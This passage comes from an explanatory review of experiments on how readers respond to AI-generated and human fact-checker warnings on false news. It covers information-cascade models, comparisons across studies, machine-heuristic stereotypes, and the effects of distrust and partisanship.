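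However, the result may not hold in other settings. The same article contrasts it with research on radiologists, who did underrate the AI. The statements also came from a research database, and readers may be more attached to their impressions of real news. Still, the experiment shows that people can underuse an AI's verdict without distrusting the AI.

### The minority who follow the AI

Individuals varied widely around the average of 0.49. Lu and colleagues (2026) also sorted participants into types by how they responded. Among those who saw the AI verdict second, about 46% gave it roughly 0.3 times the weight of their own judgment, and about 20% gave it roughly 1.8 times the weight. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either type.

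People in the 20% group will usually switch to the AI's verdict when it contradicts their own and they have seen no other opinions. The size of this group is uncertain, since each participant made only about ten judgments. But if such a group exists, the same label will affect readers very differently, and the average change in belief will describe few of them well.

### Does an agreeing verdict make people surer?

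The log-odds rule implies that a verdict should move even people who already agree with it, so the reader at 30% should become more confident that the item is false. In the 2022 experiment, however, when participants' first judgment matched the AI's verdict, seeing the verdict made no significant difference to their final answer or their confidence in it, whether or not their peers agreed with them. Participants whose first judgment differed from the AI's were significantly more likely to switch than those who saw no verdict.

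The seven-point confidence scale may partly explain this, because people who were already confident had little room to move up. Participants may also have felt that they learned nothing new when the AI agreed with them, which would be sensible if they suspected that it relied on the same clues they did. Either way, the result counts against the idea that warnings work only on readers who are already suspicious, because in this experiment the AI verdicts mainly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them.

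### Does it matter which comes first?

The order could matter because a label shown with the headline can shape readers' first impression, while readers who see the label later have to weigh it against an impression they have already formed. Platforms usually show their labels with the post.

Lu and colleagues' 2026 analysis suggests that an AI verdict anchors people's judgment more strongly when they see it before forming their own impression. One verdict weighed as much as about 3.5 peer judgments when participants saw it after forming an impression, and as much as 6.1 when they saw it before.

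The ratio of the AI's weight to the peers' weight was higher when the AI came first, mostly because the peers had less weight. The AI's estimated weight was 0.47 when it came first and 0.42 when it came second, while the peers' weight was 1.41 when the AI came first and 2.18 when it came second. (These figures are on a different scale from the ratios, and comparing them between groups assumes that both groups answered equally erratically.) The peers' weight was 2.15 in the sequences with no AI, so the unusual figure is their low weight when the AI came first.

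In the 2022 analysis, whether participants saw the AI's verdict first or second had no clear effect on the accuracy of their final judgments. Participants who saw the verdict first were more likely to agree with it in their first judgment, and more confident that it was right. Those who saw it second were more likely to switch to it when they had disagreed. Final agreement with the AI was about the same in both orders. The first person in a sequence, who had no peers to consult, gave the same final answer as the AI 64.4% of the time when the verdict came first and 65.0% when it came second.

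A second experiment in 2022, with 1,098 people, used news items with pictures and didn't tell participants that half of the items were false. Again, showing participants the AI verdict changed their accuracy, but the timing made no difference. Timing therefore probably affects how people reach a judgment more than what they decide.

### When everyone sees the same label

A peer's judgment carried much less weight than a participant's own first judgment, about 0.15 times as much when the AI verdict came second. On these estimates, a typical participant would be more likely than not to switch only if the peers who disagreed with them outnumbered those who agreed by about seven. If the AI also disagreed with them, a margin of four would be enough. The AI's influence can therefore grow as a story passes from reader to reader, because each new reader sees both the label and the judgments of people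 it has already persuaded.

Lu and colleagues (2026) model how readers judge news as an information cascade, in which people judge in turn and at some point start following earlier judgments regardless of their own impressions. In the model, each reader forms an independent impression, sees the same AI verdict as everyone else, and combines both with the earlier judgments using the log-odds rule.

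If readers believe the AI is at least as accurate as they are, the first reader follows its verdict even if their own impression differs. The second reader knows this, so they learn nothing from the first reader's judgment and follow the AI too. Every later reader does the same, so the group repeats the AI's verdict whether it is right or wrong.

If readers consider the AI less accurate than themselves, their own impressions affect their judgments at first. Suppose each reader is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, and the AI wrongly marks a true story as fake. Measured in natural log-odds that the story is true, the verdict contributes −0.41 to the evidence everyone can see, and each reader's impression is worth either +0.85 or −0.85.

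- There is a 30% chance that the first reader's impression is also "fake". The shared evidence then stands at −1.25, which no single impression can outweigh, and everyone afterwards repeats the error.
- There is a 70% chance that the first reader's impression is correct. That reader answers "real", which moves the shared evidence to +0.44. If the second reader's impression is also correct, it reaches +1.29 and everyone afterwards gets it right. If not, it falls back to −0.41 and the next reader is in the same position as the first.

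If the verdict starts out wrong, the chance x that the crowd ends up right is therefore x = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3x), which gives about 62%. If it starts out correct, the chance is about 89%. In general, if readers are right with probability q, the crowd keeps a correct verdict with probability q/(1 − q + q²) and corrects a wrong one with probability q²/(1 − q + q²). The AI's accuracy affects only how often the crowd starts with a correct verdict.

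| Readers who are each right 70% of the time | Crowd right when the AI is right | Crowd right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 75% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | 100% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| Keep judging | 89% | 62% | 82% | 86% |

A reader who is right 70% of the time would do better by following an AI that is right 75% of the time than by judging alone. But deferring makes the crowd more accurate only if the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time. When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, deferring makes sense for each reader but makes the crowd less accurate, because later readers lose the benefit of earlier readers' impressions.

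Whether readers defer to the AI depends on how accurate they think it is. If it is right 55% of the time but readers believe it is more accurate than they are, the crowd's accuracy falls from about 77% to 55%. Readers who trust a good AI too little only miss some of its benefit.

Agreement among readers also becomes harder to interpret. If ten people who are each right 70% of the time independently judge a story to be false, the odds that it is false are more than 4,000 to 1, assuming even odds at the start. If they all follow one AI that is right 85% of the time, the probability is only 85%, however many people agree. A comment section full of people calling a story fake could reflect independent judgments, a single AI's verdict, or a mix of the two.

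### Did real crowds defer?

In the 2022 experiment, the judgments in a sequence rarely all matched the AI's verdict. They did so in 4.4% of sequences when participants saw the verdict first and in 11.9% when they saw it second. But the AI clearly influenced the crowd. When it was wrong, the majority was right in 32.5% and 37.5% of sequences under the two conditions, compared with about 54% without an AI. When the AI was right, the majority was right in about 71% of sequences.

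These figures are close to what the formulas give for a crowd that keeps judging. If readers are right 51.5% of the time, such a crowd should keep 69% of correct verdicts and correct 35% of wrong ones. The match may be partly luck, since the formulas assume perfect use of the evidence and describe where a long sequence ends up, while the experiment counted the majority among about 11 people. Each condition also had only 40 sequences with a wrong verdict. Still, the match suggests that the crowds failed to correct the AI mostly because the participants knew so little about the topic, rather than because they followed it blindly.

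The model's assumption that readers form their impressions independently is less realistic. The share of judgments that agreed with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% across news items, and in about a third of the sequences the crowd settled against the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. Some stories probably sounded true or false to nearly everyone, and agreement among many readers of such a story is weak evidence that they are right, even if none of them has seen a label.

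One possible remedy is to give different readers verdicts from different AIs. Lu and colleagues ran simulations of a mixed crowd in which 40% of readers gave the AI too much weight and each AI was right 85% of the time. Replacing one shared verdict with separate ones raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. But this assumes that the AIs make mistakes independently, and systems trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes.

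### Peers, experts and the AI together

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) added an expert in three later experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*. Participants judged health headlines after seeing the judgments of three, five or seven peers and one expert in a field such as medicine or nursing, marked with a graduation-cap icon. The researchers invented the experts' judgments and made half of them wrong. The AI was always right in the first two experiments.

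The AI influenced people more than the expert did. In the first experiment, seeing a correct AI verdict instead of none raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.72, while seeing a correct expert instead of a wrong one raised them by 0.27. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that they had verified the experts' qualifications, and the figures were 0.80 for the AI and 0.60 for the expert. These figures understate the gap, because the expert's compare right advice with wrong advice, while the AI's compare right advice with no advice.

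But part of the AI's effect came through the peers, who had seen the same verdicts and were more often right as a result. The first two experiments also didn't test an AI that is sometimes wrong. In the third, an AI that was right 80% of the time improved people's judgments overall, but one that was right 55% of the time did not, because its wrong verdicts misled them.

Participants seem to have partly understood that their peers were not independent of the AI. In all three experiments, correct judgments from peers helped less when the peers agreed with the AI, while the judgments of peers who disagreed with it kept their full influence. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants realised the AI might have swayed the peers who agreed with it. This adjustment was appropriate but slight, and the experiments made it unusually easy because everyone in the AI groups saw a verdict with every headline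 and could guess that their peers had seen it too. On a social media platform, readers often can't tell whether earlier commenters saw a label before judging the story.

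## Do people heed a machine's warning as much as a person's?

On average, a machine-learning warning lowers belief in false posts about as much as a fact-checker label does. The evidence on sharing is more mixed. When Americans rate the two kinds of label in the abstract, they slightly prefer the fact-checkers' label.

### The conflicting results

The case for human fact-checkers rests mainly on an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* (2020) describes it. About 1,500 Americans saw 12 headlines, some true, some false and some satirical, and said whether they would share each story with friends on social media. The false and satirical headlines had a warning in red type underneath. The fact-checker version read "Multiple fact-checking journalists dispute the credibility of this news", and the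 AI version read "Computer algorithms using AI dispute the credibility of this news". Another version named major news outlets, and a fourth named "a majority of Americans".

Participants intended to share 43% fewer of these headlines with the fact-checker label but only 22% fewer with the AI label. The label naming the public also reduced intentions to share by 22%, and the label naming news outlets reduced them by 25%.

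Jia, Boltz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy*, found no such gap when they measured belief. They built an imitation of Twitter and showed 1,677 Americans six true and six false posts about COVID-19, each under the name of an invented liberal or conservative candidate for Congress. Labels on the false posts said that an algorithm, other users or third-party fact-checkers disputed the post's accuracy. Among liberals, all three labels lowered perceived accuracy, by 0.3 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The effects of the algorithm and fact-checker labels did not differ significantly among liberals or conservatives, whichever side the post came from. The label naming other users failed to lower perceived accuracy in one case, when conservatives read posts from their own side.

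The algorithm label may have gained some authority from the fact-checkers, though. Participants who moved the cursor over it read that the platform had developed the algorithm with third-party fact-checkers, so the study was partly comparing fact-checkers with an algorithm they had helped to build. These participants also read that the algorithm detected misinformation "quickly and accurately", while the text behind the fact-checker label described accuracy only as a goal.

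For *Journalistic interventions matter*, Jia and Lee (2024) asked 1,003 US adults in March 2022 to rate labels from four sources on how effective they were and how much confidence they inspired. On a scale from 1 to 7, fact-checkers' labels averaged 4.24, news media's 4.12, algorithms' 4.02 and other users' 3.88. The gap between fact-checkers and algorithms was significant (p = .003) but small, at about 0.16 standard deviations.

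These respondents saw an example label but did not judge any news, so their ratings show what they expected to work. Such expectations can be wrong. For example, Seo and colleagues' bar-chart label improved judgments, although few participants trusted it much.

### Horne's comparison of four warners

Horne measured both trust and sharing in the same people. The study ran on 18 and 19 May 2023 with 2,049 American adults, about half regular Facebook users and half regular Twitter users. Each scrolled through eight posts, four true and four false, which the software picked at random from 16 that fact-checkers had recently examined. The posts could be about anything, not just politics or health.

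Horne randomly divided the participants into five groups. One saw no labels. The other four saw a warning on every false post, which came from the platform, other users (the "crowd"), an AI tool or fact-checkers, depending on the group. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it. Horne converted each five-point answer into a score from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale is worth 0.5. The table shows how much each label changed the scores for false posts, compared with no label.

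| Warner | Change in trust | 95% confidence interval | Change in sharing intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.160 | −0.207 to −0.113 | −0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.174 to −0.081 | −0.072 |
| Crowd | −0.117 | −0.165 to −0.070 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Platform | −0.108 | −0.155 to −0.061 | −0.070 |

All four labels lowered trust. The AI label lowered it most, but only by 0.033 points more than the fact-checker label on the five-point scale.

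Even the larger gaps between warners could easily be chance. Five groups make ten pairs to compare, and Horne corrected for the number of comparisons with the formula

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which gives the probability that at least one of ten independent tests would produce a p-value that small by luck. The AI label's lead over the platform label had a p-value of .010, which becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ .096. Its lead over the crowd label goes from .043 to .356, and its lead over the fact-checker label, which was not significant to begin with, goes from .170 to .845. So no warner was reliably better than another, although each label's effect on trust, compared with no label, easily survived the correction.

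This doesn't prove that the warners are equally effective. The estimated gap between the AI and fact-checker labels is 0.033 in the AI label's favor, with a margin of error of about 0.047, so the AI label could be ahead by as much as 0.08 or behind by as much as 0.014. An experiment of this design would need about 8,500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.033, even without the correction.

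The AI, fact-checker and platform labels had almost the same effect on sharing. But the labels again had little room to reduce sharing, because the group without labels already averaged −3.26 on a total score for four false posts that could range from −4 to +4. Participants also rated their trust in each post just before saying whether they would share it, and thinking about accuracy can itself make people less willing to share.

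### People who distrust news organisations

The averages are similar, but there is a larger difference between groups of readers. Before showing the posts, Horne asked participants three questions about the ability, benevolence and integrity of news organisations, and combined the answers into a score from −6 (strong distrust) to +6 (strong trust).

Among participants who scored below zero, the AI label reduced trust in false posts by 0.471 standard deviations. The fact-checker label reduced it by 0.213 and the crowd label by 0.198, while the platform label had no significant effect. In this group, the AI label was significantly more effective than each of the others (p < .01). Among participants who scored zero or higher, all four labels reduced trust in false posts, and the AI label was no more effective than the others.

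Horne also fitted a model in which each label's effect can rise or fall steadily with trust in news organisations. Writing T for the news-trust score, the estimated effects on total trust in the four false posts are:

AI label: −0.601 − 0.010T

Fact-checker label: −0.562 − 0.085T

| Trust in news organisations (T) | Effect of AI label | Effect of fact-checker label |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
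| −1 (the median participant) | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| +2 | −0.62 | −0.73 |

The AI label had about the same effect on people regardless of how much they trusted the news. The fact-checker label had more effect on people who trusted the news more, and the two labels had equal effects at a trust score of about +0.5. This makes sense if readers see fact-checkers as part of the news media and an AI tool as something separate.

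It also means that the average result depends on who takes part. Horne's participants averaged about −1.5, which favours the AI label. For a sample averaging +2, the same model predicts that the fact-checker label would do better, even though people with the same score would respond just as they did in Horne's sample. This could help explain Yaqub and colleagues' result, but only if their participants trusted the news more than Horne's did.

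The pattern needs replication. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives p ≈ .03 for the difference between the two slopes, but this was one of several such differences Horne could have found. Horne also looked at trust in social media and political leaning, and political leaning did not significantly change any label's effect.

Some participants gave explanations that fit the pattern. One wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". In the AI group, "the AI" was the most common two-word phrase in participants' explanations, with 418 uses. People in the other groups tended to write about "the warning" rather than who had issued it. A warning from an AI may have been more noticeable in May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, so some of its advantage could have come from novelty.

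### Two opposed stereotypes about machines

Psychologists of technology use the term "machine heuristic" for people's habit of judging a machine's output by their general beliefs about machines. *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a positive version, in which people believe machines are objective, accurate and unbiased, from a negative one, in which they believe machines are too mechanical and simplistic for tasks that require human understanding.

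The same reader might think both that an algorithm has no political agenda and that it can't recognise a joke. Suppose that naming an AI as the warner raises a reader's trust by 0.3 points because it seems objective, and lowers it by 0.3 points because it seems to lack judgment. An experiment that compares only average trust in AI and human warners will then find no difference, because the two effects cancel out. If readers worry mainly about bias in a story, the first effect might grow to 0.5 points, which would put the AI 0.2 points ahead. If the story requires careful interpretation, the AI might fall behind by the same amount.

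Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, looked for these opposing effects in a preregistered experiment with 291 US adults. Participants saw headlines in simulated social media posts, with verdicts from either an AI system or human fact-checkers. The verdicts came with one of three kinds of justification:

- Some cited information that contradicted the post.
- Some pointed to suspicious wording or unusual phrasing in the post.
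- Some gave no reason.

Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall, according to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Penn State's account of the study. Positive and negative stereotypes of AI predicted participants' trust in the verdict in opposite directions. The negative stereotype was more likely to come to mind when the verdict rested on contradicting evidence. Participants thought AI was good at spotting telltale features of a post but preferred people for piecing together evidence from several sources.

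Liao argues that this is why studies that only ask which fact-checker people trust more "get a lot of inconsistent results". The explanation is plausible and fits Horne's findings fairly well, since objectivity should matter most to people who suspect the news media of bias. Jia and colleagues' participants likewise rated the algorithm label as more objective and less politically biased than the label from other users.

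However, the experiment may have found equal trust only because its sample was too small to detect a difference, which weakens the evidence for cancellation. With about 145 people per source, it could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the true gap in trust were 0.16 standard deviations, as Jia and Lee found in their survey, a study of this size would have a little over a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

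Liao and colleagues also measured the stereotypes but could not assign people to hold them. A participant who agreed with a verdict for some other reason might afterwards describe the machine as objective. To show that the stereotypes cause the trust, researchers would need to change one of them, for example by giving some participants evidence that an algorithm is politically neutral, and see whether trust changed too.

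The negative stereotype may also be out of date, since it applies less to a language model that searches for evidence than to a classifier that scores a post's wording. S. Shyam Sundar, who co-wrote the study, told Penn State that AI can sift evidence from many sources much more efficiently than people can, "despite what people think".

But an AI fact-checker isn't necessarily wrong to show evidence. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections from people, AI and both together, some relying on evidence and others on authority. Participants found the AI's corrections less credible when they relied on authority, though the difference was smaller among those with stronger machine heuristic beliefs. Evidence may make readers wonder whether a machine can interpret it, but an appeal to authority, such as the label "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm", gives them only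 the machine's reputation to go on.

### A machine and a person together

If readers like a machine's objectivity but miss human judgment, a warning from both might work better than a warning from either alone. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) tested this with 480 people, who read corrections of misinformation about health or social issues. The stated source of the correction was a human, an AI or a human working with an AI.

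People rated the correction's quality lower and had more negative attitudes when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. They rated its quality higher when it came from a human and an AI together. Both the AI and the joint source made people think about the characteristics of machines, so the joint source's higher ratings didn't come from hiding the machine's role. Presumably the human reassured readers about judgment while the machine still seemed objective, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

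This result may not apply to labels, for two reasons. Participants rated full corrections, which offer more to evaluate than a one-line warning, and a correction that people rate highly may not change what they believe. In the experiments on belief, Jia and colleagues' algorithm label is perhaps the closest to a joint label, because of the text about working with fact-checkers. It did as well as the fact-checker label, but no better.

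Studies that measured belief have generally found that AI involvement makes little difference. In three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, described fact-checks as the work of people, as written by AI, or as written by people and retrieved by AI. The fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew AI was involved, even among readers who had not viewed AI positively beforehand. *More Than Just Warnings* (2025) reports an experiment with 537 people in which the source of a credibility indicator had little effect on their opinions of the news, although it did affect how informative they found the indicator.

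### Why do the comparisons disagree?

The studies differ in what they measured, when they took place and how they described the warner, but the experiment on Republicans' engagement mentioned earlier helps in comparing them. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, recruited 1,450 Republicans in September 2025 and showed them 17 posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false. Each false post was equally likely to carry a label from fact-checkers, a label from other users, a label from AI or no label. Among participants who engaged with at least one post, the AI label reduced engagement with false posts by 2.3 percentage points, from 57.5%. The fact-checker label reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not significant. The difference between the two labels' effects was significant (p < .05).

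The last column of the table below gives the AI label's effect as a percentage of the fact-checker label's effect. The figures for Jia and colleagues are simple averages over liberal and conservative participants and posts.

| Experiment | Outcome for false items | Fact-checker label | AI label | AI as % of fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaqub and colleagues, published 2020 | Intended shares (including satire) | −43% | −22% | 51% |
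| Jia and colleagues, begun 2021 | Perceived accuracy, 1 to 7 | −0.53 | −0.57 | 106% |
| Jia and colleagues, begun 2021 | Sharing intention, 1 to 7 | −0.26 | −0.21 | 80% |
| Horne, 2023 | Trust, −1 to +1 | −0.127 | −0.160 | 126% |
| Horne, 2023 | Sharing intention, −1 to +1 | −0.072 | −0.068 | 94% |
| Hegemann, 2025 | Engagement (Republicans only) | −1.0 points | −2.3 points | 230% |

The comparison seems to depend somewhat on whether a study measures belief or sharing. In both experiments that measured both, the AI label did better against the fact-checker label on belief than on sharing. The year and the sample can't explain this, because the same people judged the same posts. Jia and colleagues suggest that measuring different outcomes may explain why their results differ from Yaqub and colleagues'. Lan and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that whether a fact-checker is AI or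 human affects what people intend to do, such as forwarding or flagging a story, more than what they believe.

The differences between belief and sharing in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and neither later experiment found an advantage for fact-checkers on sharing close to the two-to-one advantage found in 2020. If the differences are real, one possible reason is that sharing is public. People might mind being contradicted by journalists in front of their friends more than by an algorithm, even if both warnings leave them equally doubtful.

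Growing familiarity with AI could explain more of the change. In the four rows on sharing and engagement, the AI label's relative effect rises with each experiment, from 51% to 230%. Republicans in Yaqub and colleagues' experiment intended to share 8.1% more false or satirical headlines with the AI label, while Republicans in Hegemann's experiment engaged with about 4% fewer false posts. Hegemann points out that many people had started using generative AI in everyday life in the meantime.

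The trend is less convincing than it first appears. The 230% figure comes from dividing by a fact-checker effect close to zero, so a small change in that effect would change the figure greatly. Hegemann also counted comments as engagement, and comments can be critical. In an experiment on belief that Jia and colleagues began in March 2021, long before most people had used a chatbot, participants already responded to an algorithm as much as to fact-checkers. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated AI corrections below human ones in a study published in 2026, which would be odd if familiarity steadily improved people's opinion of machine fact-checkers.

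As readers become familiar with AI systems, their reactions to a warning may depend on which system issues it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that chatbots' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-checks, their reactions to those from Grok, the chatbot on X, divided along party lines.

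The wording of the labels may also have caused the 2020 result. "Multiple fact-checking journalists" suggests several people who may have checked the story separately. By the log-odds rule, agreement among independent checkers deserves more weight than a single verdict, so readers could reasonably have preferred that label without any prejudice against machines. "Computer algorithms using AI" is much vaguer, whereas Horne's warning from an "AI tool" and Jia and colleagues' "misinformation detection algorithm" described something built for the task.

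Jia and colleagues also note that many of Yaqub's participants could not recall the label they had seen. Forgetting who issued a warning would normally make the labels look more alike, so this weakness doesn't readily explain a large gap. In their own study, Jia and colleagues excluded the 151 people who failed the recall question and still found no significant difference between algorithms and fact-checkers.

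Small samples are probably enough to explain the remaining disagreements about belief. If the real difference between an AI label and a fact-checker label is as small as Horne's estimate, experiments with a few hundred people per group will often produce opposite results by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Yaqub and colleagues' result, because one label had twice the effect of the other in a sample of about 1,500. A direct test would repeat their experiment with the original headlines and labels, and add a version in which the AI label is as specific as the one naming journalists.

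## Who heeds the warning, and does it take trust?

A fact-checker label lowers belief in false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers, although it works better on people who trust them. The same is probably true of machine-learning warnings, but there is less evidence for it. Readers also weigh a warning against the publisher's reputation. Their politics more consistently affect which stories they believe than whether they prefer an AI's warning to a person's.

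### Warnings from people whom readers distrust

The main evidence comes from 21 experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand ran with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants in ten experiments rated the accuracy of headlines, and those in the other eleven said how likely they were to share them (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024). Each person judged 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. A control group saw no labels, while the rest saw fact-checker labels on most of the false headlines.

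On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024). The reductions were smaller among participants with little trust in fact-checkers, at 12.9% and 16.7%. These are percentages of the control group's level, not percentage points. If people believed 40% of the false headlines without labels, a 27.6% reduction would leave 29% and a 12.9% reduction 35%.

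Among distrustful participants, the labels had a little under half of their average effect on belief, but about two-thirds of their average effect on sharing. In an earlier analysis of the experiments, Martel likewise found that trust changed the labels' effect on belief, but found no evidence that it changed their effect on sharing. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the labels worked even on the least trusting quarter of participants and on those furthest to the right, with no sign of backfiring.

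In a separate survey of 1,000 people, Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, whether the organisation leaned left or right. Republicans who knew more about how news is produced, did better on a reasoning test or had better web skills trusted them even less, so the distrust does not seem to come from ignorance. Among Democrats, these things made no difference.

### Why a distrusted warning can still work

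Martel and Rand offer five possible explanations, two of which imply that the distrust is weaker than it appears. Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do, without firmly believing it. Or people may be sceptical of fact-checkers in general but still recognise that a particular headline is false.

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, in which participants rated individual fact-checks, provides some support for this. Converted back to the original seven-point scale, Trump supporters' trust averaged about 4.4 and Biden supporters' about 4.8. The gap was statistically significant, but both averages were above the midpoint.

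People may also trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. By the log-odds rule, this distrust shouldn't make a label less convincing. Suppose fact-checkers examine 60% of Republican stories and 20% of Democratic ones, and label 90% of the false stories they examine and 5% of the true ones. A false Republican story then has a 54% chance of getting a label, and a true one has a 3% chance. For Democratic stories, the figures are 18% and 1%. In both cases, a label is 18 times as likely on a false story as on a true one, so it is equally strong evidence even though the selection is unfair to Republicans.

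The labels had less effect on distrustful participants, so some of them presumably doubted the verdicts too. But a reader would need a very low opinion of fact-checkers to be justified in ignoring a label. In an invented example, a reader believes a story is 50% likely to be true, and thinks fact-checkers label 80% of false stories and 40% of true ones. A label doubles the odds that the story is false, which lowers the reader's belief to 33%. If the reader thought fact-checkers labeled only 10% of true stories, belief would drop to 11%. A low opinion of fact-checkers could therefore cut a label's effect by about half and still leave a useful warning.

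The other two explanations depend less on who gives the warning. A label may prompt people to look at the headline again and notice other signs that it is false. People may also worry that sharing something labelled false would damage their reputation, which could be why distrust made less difference to sharing than to belief. But participants only said what they would share, so this explanation would hold only if they answered as if their friends could see them.

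The experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes, which matters for machine-learning warnings. If labels work mainly by prompting people to look again, a machine's label should work as well as a person's. But if they work because people privately respect fact-checkers' skill, a machine's label would work only if people respected the machine's skill too.

### Openly partisan fact-checkers

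Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, gave participants an explicit reason to distrust the warnings. In April 2024, 216 Americans, about half of them liberal and half conservative, rated the accuracy of six true and six false political headlines from 1 to 7. For one group, the false headlines carried warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers had told them leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Another group saw warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite bias, and a third saw no warnings.

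The table shows the average ratings of the false headlines. (The 1.99 is a calculation from the other published averages.)

| Readers and false headlines | No warning | Fact-checker from reader's side | Fact-checker from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, pro-liberal headlines | 3.77 | 2.46 | 2.37 |
| Liberals, pro-conservative headlines | 2.32 | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| Conservatives, pro-conservative headlines | 4.71 | 2.87 | 3.19 |
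| Conservatives, pro-liberal headlines | 2.45 | 1.99 | 1.73 |

Warnings from the opposing side worked about as well as warnings from the reader's own side. Ratings fell most for headlines that suited the reader's politics, probably because readers believed those most to begin with. Conservatives' ratings of pro-conservative headlines fell by 1.5 points even when the warning came from the Blue Fact-Checker. Ratings of true headlines, which had no warnings, did not change significantly.

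Lee and colleagues draw attention to the last row, where only the Blue Fact-Checker significantly lowered conservatives' ratings of pro-liberal headlines. They suggest that a warning is more convincing when it goes against the warner's own side. This makes sense under the log-odds rule, because a fact-checker that is reluctant to flag liberal stories presumably has good evidence when it does. In three of the four rows, the fact-checker on the headline's side did slightly better, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. But each average comes from 30 to 38 people, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

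The warnings also came with a short correction, so participants who distrusted the fact-checker could still find the correction convincing. The label "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" alone gives readers no correction to judge.

### Does the result carry over to machines?

Martel and Rand's labels named human fact-checkers, so applying their result to machine-learning warnings is an inference. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that researchers know far less about how the public sees AI fact-checking. One encouraging sign is that Seo and colleagues' bar-chart label improved judgments although few participants trusted it. Chae and Tewksbury's experiments are the closest counterpart to Martel and Rand's work, and in them fact-checks credited to AI helped even people who had no favourable opinion of AI beforehand.

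All of these studies compare people who already differed in trust, and who differ in other ways too. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instead induced distrust in randomly chosen participants. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold.

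Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party. Among participants who saw no message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who saw the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% with no message and 22.1% with the strongest one.

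Distrust therefore reduces an AI's influence, but in this experiment ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of it. Participants who read the strongest message stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Distrust might weaken a one-line warning more, because the warning, unlike ChatGPT, offers no arguments that a distrustful reader can still judge on their merits.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two studies of politically slanted chatbots. The researchers built one left-leaning and one right-leaning fact-checker from GPT-5.1 by restricting each to news outlets from one side and instructing it to reflect that side's views. Participants rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about it, and rated it again. The 412 people in the first study used both chatbots, while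 the 293 in the second chose one.

When the chatbot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by an average of 0.78 points in the first study and 0.85 in the second. How far participants felt the chatbot was from their own politics made no significant difference. It did matter for true headlines in the first study, but only when the headline was also far from the participant's politics. The researchers' model gives the change in trust for each extra step of political distance between participant and chatbot as

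0.099 − 0.051D

where D is the distance between participant and headline on a seven-point political scale. At D = 2, the chatbot's politics hardly matter. At D = 5, each step reduces the gain in trust by about 0.16 points. The average gain for true headlines was 0.93, so a distant chatbot could lose much of its effect when it confirmed news that a reader didn't want to hear.

These studies had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings could have come from participants thinking the researchers expected it. But that wouldn't explain why the chatbot's politics made so little difference to how much the ratings changed. Politics had more effect on which chatbot people chose, with 88.8% of liberals picking the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picking the right-leaning one. Distrust may therefore matter more when readers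 have to ask for a fact-check than when a platform shows one to everybody.

### The outlet as a competing cue

Readers also have opinions about whoever published the story, which is why Seo and colleagues removed outlet names from their second experiment.

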